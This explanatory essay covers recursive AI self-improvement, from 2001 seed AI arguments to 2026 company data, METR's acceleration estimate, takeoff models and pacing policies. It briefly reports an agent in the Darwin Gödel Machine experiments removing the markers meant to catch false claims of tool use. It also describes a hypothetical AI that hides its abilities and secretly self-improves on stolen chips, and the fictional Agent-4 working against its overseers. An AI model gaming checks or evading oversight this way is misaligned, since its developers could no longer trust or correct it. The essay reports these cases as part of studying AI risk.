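In *Varieties of Doom*, a long essay from 2025, John David Pressman, a writer and programmer who works with language models, examined the older assumptions. He takes several kinds of AI disaster seriously, including wars fought with cheap autonomous weapons and an intelligent species that replaces us, but he doubts the one that the early writers feared most.

He argues first that computing power has turned out to be a bigger obstacle than brilliant design, which counts against the idea that a small team in a basement could build a seed AI. He adds that many people had hoped for such a team as well as feared it, because they thought a few clever friends with the right theory could use self-improvement to bring about a wonderful future. They were disappointed to learn that AI takes enormous data centres.

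Pressman next disputes Yudkowsky's claim that possible minds differ so much that two AIs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. Separately trained models often represent the world in similar ways. Researchers have translated the internal numbers of one model into those of another without any matching examples. This suggests that training on the same world pushes different networks towards the same concepts.

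But similar concepts do not guarantee similar goals. One reader quoted an OpenAI employee who said that repeating the final stage of training on the same data, with a different random start, gives a model a slightly different personality. Pressman replied that this stage, reinforcement learning, is less predictable than learning from text, because the model trains on its own attempts and can get stuck in odd habits. If so, his argument is weakest for the stage of training that companies increasingly rely on.

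He also says that, contrary to what Bostrom implied in 2014, AIs will probably understand what people mean by an instruction well before they are superintelligent. Readers argued over whether this was fair to Bostrom, who had written that an AI might understand that its programmers meant something else and carry on anyway, because its goal was what they had actually written. Language models haven't disproved that, but they understand ordinary requests while they are still weak enough to correct, so their makers can describe the behaviour they want in plain words and use the model's own understanding to train it. In 2001 Yudkowsky had to plan for an AI that might start improving itself before it understood what people meant.

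### A clearer claim or a new one?

The versions agree that AI could end up far beyond us. They disagree about how it gets there:

| Version | What carries AI past people | Must one AI redesign itself first? |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | A program that understands and rewrites its own design | Yes |
| Christiano, 2018 | AI that does a growing share of the research | No |
| Drexler, 2019 | Many research tools that help to build each other | No |
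| Soares and Bensinger, 2022 | Any AI that is general enough | Perhaps, but it could become dangerous before that |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | A sudden gain in an AI that people grew by training | No, this comes late |

Christiano and Drexler openly replaced the old mechanism. In their accounts, there is still a feedback loop, but it runs across companies or tools, and people have a much better chance of seeing it happen.

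MIRI's revisions are harder to classify. Separating the claim that AI will far surpass us from the claim that a seed AI will do it clarifies the argument, and the first claim looks stronger now than it did in 2001. But in the early texts, the seed AI explained why the rise would be so fast and why one project would win. Without it, those conclusions need new support, and the comparison with chimpanzees provides only some of it. Yudkowsky hadn't entirely dropped the seed AI route by 2021. In his comments on Christiano's essay, he described an AI at DeepMind that helps to build its successors, learns to hide its abilities and secretly improves a copy of itself on stolen chips. He stressed that this was one possibility among many.

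The conclusion has stayed much the same, but the argument for it has changed. Someone can make that change honestly if new reasons turn up as old ones fail. But AlphaGo Zero and its successors can't vindicate the original argument, because they surpassed people by a route that wasn't part of it. The newer argument is also harder to test. Researchers can in principle test the original by measuring how much each round of self-improvement adds and how long it takes, but nobody has said how to recognise a threshold of generality before an AI has crossed it.

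## Is AI improving itself now, and does it resemble a seed AI?

Researchers can now measure some rounds of self-improvement. In small experiments, coding programs rewrite their own code and are tested after each change. Staff at the large AI companies also use each model to help build the next one. The experiments look more like a seed AI, but the companies' work affects the speed of AI progress far more.

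### Programs that rewrite their own code

Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine could rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Godel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system improves a coding agent, which consists of a language model and a program that gives the model instructions and tools, such as a file editor. One round goes like this:

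1. The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those that score well and have few descendants.
2. That agent studies the record of a task it failed and decides how to change its own code.
3. It makes the change, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of real programming problems. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, and otherwise the system discards it.

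The archive lets the system go back to a mediocre agent whose descendants may be better than those of the current best agent. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the test problems, up from 20 per cent at the start. It had gained better tools for viewing and editing files, and it now wrote several solutions and chose among them.

The researchers also ran a version in which the original agent made every change, so no agent could use its own improvements to make further ones. That version reached 39 per cent. Ordinary trial and error therefore accounts for about 19 of the 30 points gained, and recursion for the other 11. The split is rough, but few experiments have measured the effect of recursion so directly.

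The agents got better tools and workflows, but the language model they ran on, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same, as did the rules for choosing agents and keeping the archive. Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to improve its mind as well.

Eurisko's problem also came back in an experiment meant to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used their tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect false claims.

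Several systems from 2026 can change more of themselves or search more cleverly. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agent to develop by how well its descendants do, rather than by its own score, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). The system in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) makes controlled comparisons between agents to find which code changes helped. Hyperagents can edit their own editing procedure, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). *HELIX* (2026) departs further from the original design, with a cycle that changes both the model and the code around it.

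Scores have also risen. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports scores of 56.7 per cent for the Huxley-Gödel Machine and 78.3 per cent for a later system on a set of 60 problems. However, the two used different language models, so much of the difference may come from the models rather than self-improvement.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, improves programs other than itself. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person describes the task, supplies a first program and writes an evaluator to score each new version. Language models alter the better programs, the evaluator scores the results, and the best are kept for further rounds. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), researchers used it to find new mathematical constructions.

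Using an AI system to speed up AI training creates a loop. AlphaEvolve runs on Google's Gemini models, and it made one routine used in training Gemini 23 per cent faster. Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* reports that this cut total training time by about 1 per cent, which implies that the routine took up only about a twentieth of that time. A 1 per cent saving is worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but it means that a model that would have taken 100 days to train is ready only one day sooner.

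### What the companies report

Inside the companies, AI contributes to many more steps, and the model itself changes from one generation to the next. Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic's staff merge into the company's systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent*. In one recurring test, each new model has to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

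The typical engineer now merges about eight times as much code as before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Google's figures suggest that AI writes most of the company's code but has done little to speed up its AI research. In October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) listed "no significant end-to-end acceleration" as its first finding on AI research. "End-to-end" covers the whole process, from an idea to a finished model. The company based this partly on a survey of 12 senior staff, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), a Russian news report. AI wrote more than 75 per cent of production code. The share of code changes that staff handed over entirely to an agent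 rose from 7.5 per cent in April to 11.9 per cent in September, but about 88 per cent still needed a human to steer or contribute.

The same news report describes an internal index based on 92 tests. The index had risen by 0.118 points a month since April 2026, about 30 per cent faster than the previous 0.091, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more money and computing power.

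A month later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that AI's growing role in building its successors was driving the recent leap in Gemini's abilities, as Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. He gave no figure for how much AI had helped, according to unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026). Google had released three more Gemini models since Argon, so the situation may have changed after the October report, but without a figure his remark is much weaker evidence than the report. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had meanwhile said that the company was "pretty far from the end state" of recursive self-improvement, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*.

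In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI reports how often its agents finish research tasks alone. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The rate also depended heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35 per cent at launching them.

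### Why most of the code can bring only a modest speed-up

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks: four for programming and six for choosing ideas, waiting for experiments and interpreting the results. If AI makes the programming ten times faster, the project takes 6.4 weeks, so research goes about 1.6 times as fast. Even if the programming took no time, the other six weeks of work would remain, so research could go only about 1.7 times as fast.

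The share of code that AI writes also reflects the number of lines rather than their value. When AI makes code easy to produce, people ask for programs they would never have written by hand, and someone may still have to check them. Pichai called Google's 75 per cent figure meaningless because AI now influences every part of the code.

The same reasoning applies to a whole company. The argument in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* depends on what "4x" means. If AI help were worth as much as having every employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking, that would be a reason to expect powerful AI much sooner. The post considers a gain that large very unlikely. A commenter on the post added that most employees could become four times faster while the company sped up much less, because relieving the tightest bottleneck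 only helps until the next one limits the work.

People also misjudge how much AI helps them. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) summarises a trial in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed the tools made them faster. Those tools are long out of date, but self-reports are still unreliable. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in October 2026, Anthropic employees using its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR, which collected the estimates, considered them very weak evidence.

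### An outside estimate of the speed-up

METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. In November, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On an index of benchmark scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In a passage quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR said it would not be surprised if the true acceleration was as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Much of the acceleration shows up only in scores for models that Anthropic had not released, so people following its public models could have missed it.

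METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for around 80 per cent of it, although Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR was very unsure of this number. By that estimate, if Anthropic now makes two years of progress in one, AI would have contributed about 0.8 of the extra year.

The estimate is uncertain for three reasons. The index covers well-specified tasks with answers that are easy to check, and AI may improve faster on these than on other tasks. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the later period look faster. Finally, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement.

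In its August risk report, Anthropic had said its research was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, 2026). METR thought the report understated the overall acceleration, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Google's findings do not necessarily conflict with METR's, because the 30 per cent increase in Google's index matches the bottom of METR's range. A few months of scores are so noisy that the two companies could be much closer than "doubled" and "no significant acceleration" suggest.

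### When would faster research keep getting faster?

If the pace of AI progress doubled once and then held steady, powerful AI would arrive sooner, but there would be no intelligence explosion. An explosion would require each improvement to speed up research by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next one. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth of Forethought, a research organisation, modelled whether AI progress could accelerate through better algorithms alone, with the number of chips held fixed.

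Their question concerns the time after AI has taken over all the research. If a better algorithm halves the computing an AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the easiest discoveries come first, so each further improvement takes more work. Davidson and Eth combined these effects in a number called *r*:

*each doubling of total research effort so far brings* r *doublings of software efficiency*

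Suppose that *r* is 1.2 and that the first doubling of total effort takes 12 weeks. Software efficiency rises by a factor of 2^1.2, or about 2.3. The next doubling requires twice as much new research, but the AIs now do 2.3 times as much research per week. It therefore takes 12 × 2 ÷ 2.3, or about 10.4 weeks. If *r* is 0.8, efficiency rises only 1.74-fold and the next doubling takes 13.8 weeks. The gap then widens:

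| | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling of total effort | 12 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Second doubling | 10.4 weeks | 13.8 weeks |
| Eleventh doubling | 3 weeks | 48 weeks |
| Time taken by the first ten doublings | 70 weeks | 242 weeks |
| Rise in software efficiency after ten doublings | 4,096-fold | 256-fold |

When *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. When *r* is below 1, progress slows but does not stop, whereas the total in Yudkowsky's chain reaction levels off when *k* is below 1. Even with an *r* of 0.8, software becomes 256 times as efficient in less than five years. When *r* is above 1, the doublings keep getting shorter until the software approaches some physical limit or *r* falls.

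Thorstad's point that ideas become harder to find does not settle the matter, because *r* already accounts for the rising difficulty. The outcome depends on how quickly the difficulty rises. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated *r* from the history of several kinds of software and got about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision. Davidson and Tom Houlden later guessed 1.2 for AI research, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which is wide enough to include both a steady slowdown and a very rapid explosion.

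Davidson and Houlden gave about a 60 per cent chance that full automation of AI research would fit more than three years' worth of progress into one year, and only about a 20 per cent chance that it would fit in more than ten. Their central forecast is therefore for progress that is extremely fast by ordinary standards, but much slower than a takeoff of hours or weeks.

### Do experiments need more chips?

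The strongest reason to doubt the model is that researchers have to train AI systems to find out which training methods work, and that takes chips. If the number of chips stayed fixed, a thousand times as many AI researchers would have to share them, and most might spend their time waiting. In the ten-week project, if three of the weeks were spent on experiments that nobody could shorten, even infinitely fast thinkers would speed it up only 3.3-fold.

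Davidson replies that the same chips can yield more over time. Better algorithms let researchers train a model of a given ability with less computing power, so they can run more experiments. Better researchers can also choose more informative experiments, catch mistakes before a run starts, stop failing runs early and test ideas on small models.

Whether this works depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. If a training method that helps a small model often fails on a large one, researchers need experiments near the size of the best current models. Companies tend to make those models larger as computing gets cheaper, so greater efficiency would not necessarily allow many more of these experiments. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined data from four leading AI developers. In their basic model, researchers could substitute for chips quite easily, but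 when Whitfill and Wu accounted for the growing scale of frontier experiments, researchers could hardly substitute for chips at all.

METR found no convincing evidence that a shortage of chips for experiments, or any other bottleneck, would significantly hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. The finding is also weak evidence about *r*, which applies to a world with a fixed number of chips and no human researchers, because Anthropic has many human researchers and keeps getting more chips.

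### The takeoff in "AI 2027"

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and four co-authors turned this kind of model into a story. *AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses its models mainly to speed up its own research. In March 2027, it has an AI that programs as well as the best humans but works faster and more cheaply. By September, hundreds of thousands of copies of a successor, Agent-4, make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Superintelligence arrives around the end of the year.

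The takeoff from an excellent programmer to a superintelligence therefore takes about nine months, which is slower than the hard takeoff of 2001 and faster than the soft one. Many people also see it happen. OpenBrain's staff watch the AIs do most of the research, the White House knows about the programme, and China has stolen an earlier model. Staff find evidence that Agent-4 is working against them, and the story branches when they have to decide whether to slow down.

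The title *AI 2027* was never a firm prediction that everything would happen in 2027, and some of its authors already expected it to take longer. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project released a new model that put the full automation of programming about three years later than its old model had, mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In spring 2026, the group moved its forecasts earlier again.

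METR's estimate is directly relevant to that reason, because it suggests a large speed-up at Anthropic while people still do much of the work. In thezvi's view, a doubled pace in October 2026 was several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Reaching one early stage ahead of schedule doesn't show that the later stages will happen, since they depend on *r* and on chips.

People inside the companies give even shorter forecasts. Hindustan Times reported that most of the researchers Gladstone AI interviewed for an October 2026 report, including some at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, expected recursive self-improvement to begin within three to 12 months. They have seen data that outsiders have not, but they may have been using "recursive self-improvement" loosely, since it can mean anything from AI that helps with research to AI that builds its successor alone.

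### Rules for a takeoff that takes months

Policy proposals now assume that people can watch self-improvement happen and have time to slow it down. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that safety work needed more time to catch up. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside each leading company, setting common standards and limits on speed among companies in democracies, and then attempting a global agreement, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

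Amodei's second essay, in November, called for a law that would make companies wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. People would study the new model during the wait, which might last 60 to 90 days. Amodei compared the delay to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has begun a smaller version and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. The company also put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers "both infeasible and undesirable", as quoted by thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

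A compulsory wait would limit the number of rounds. With a 60-day wait, a company could use at most about six much stronger models in succession each year, and with a 90-day wait about four. In the example where *r* is 1.2, the doublings shrink from 12 weeks to three. Either wait would stop the rounds from becoming that short whatever the value of *r*, which is useful because nobody knows it.

The rule's effect would depend heavily on what counts as a new model. The Darwin Gödel Machine's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent without any change to its language model, so a law that applied only to newly trained models could miss such gains. A company might also divide one large advance into several small ones. And a waiting period would not help against a hard takeoff of a few hours, because the takeoff would be over before the waiting period began.

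Outsiders would also need a way to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the delayed training or will see the day it begins, and that the company decides which work counts as safety research, and so is exempt from the 14-day rule. The post also notes that, before its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors about a delay of more than a month and described it as a business risk. This supports the claim that Anthropic postponed something, but not the exact length of the delay.

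A delay at one company may achieve little, because smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic and its competitors are not waiting. OpenAI favours requiring companies to measure and publish signs of recursive self-improvement. This would help others see when a delay was needed, though it would not itself slow anything down.

### Set beside the picture of 2001

The table uses Yudkowsky's cautious assumptions for 2001, which he also thought the likeliest on speed:

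| | Seed AI, 2001 | *AI 2027* | The companies in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Weeks or hours | About nine months | Perhaps twice the earlier pace at Anthropic, and no clear change at Google DeepMind |
| Number of actors | One AI gets far ahead | One company leads by a few months | Several companies have similar models |
| Human involvement | People become unnecessary | People supervise, then struggle to follow | People choose the direction and contribute to most of the work |
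| Visibility | Possibly none | Insiders and the government see most of it | Companies publish figures but withhold important evidence |

The last column is the least like a hard takeoff, but it describes an earlier stage than the other two. Yudkowsky's scales also had people doing most of the work until the AI could continue without them. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but that Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". People's continued involvement in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about how fast AI would improve without them.

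The number of actors is a clearer difference. Unlike the projects Yudkowsky had in mind, the leading companies build similar models, hire from each other and release products that their rivals can study. A research method that doubles one company's pace may not stay secret for long, which supports Hanson's view. But if *r* is well above 1, a lead of a few months could still become very large before the others caught up.

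The improving system is also much larger than the single program of the early texts. In 2026, the loop includes thousands of model copies, large data centres and the staff who decide what to train, and no person or AI involved fully understands the resulting network. The system's size makes the process hard to hide, but the methods behind it can still be kept secret. When Anthropic removed those methods from METR's report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that publishing them could give others a road map for going faster.
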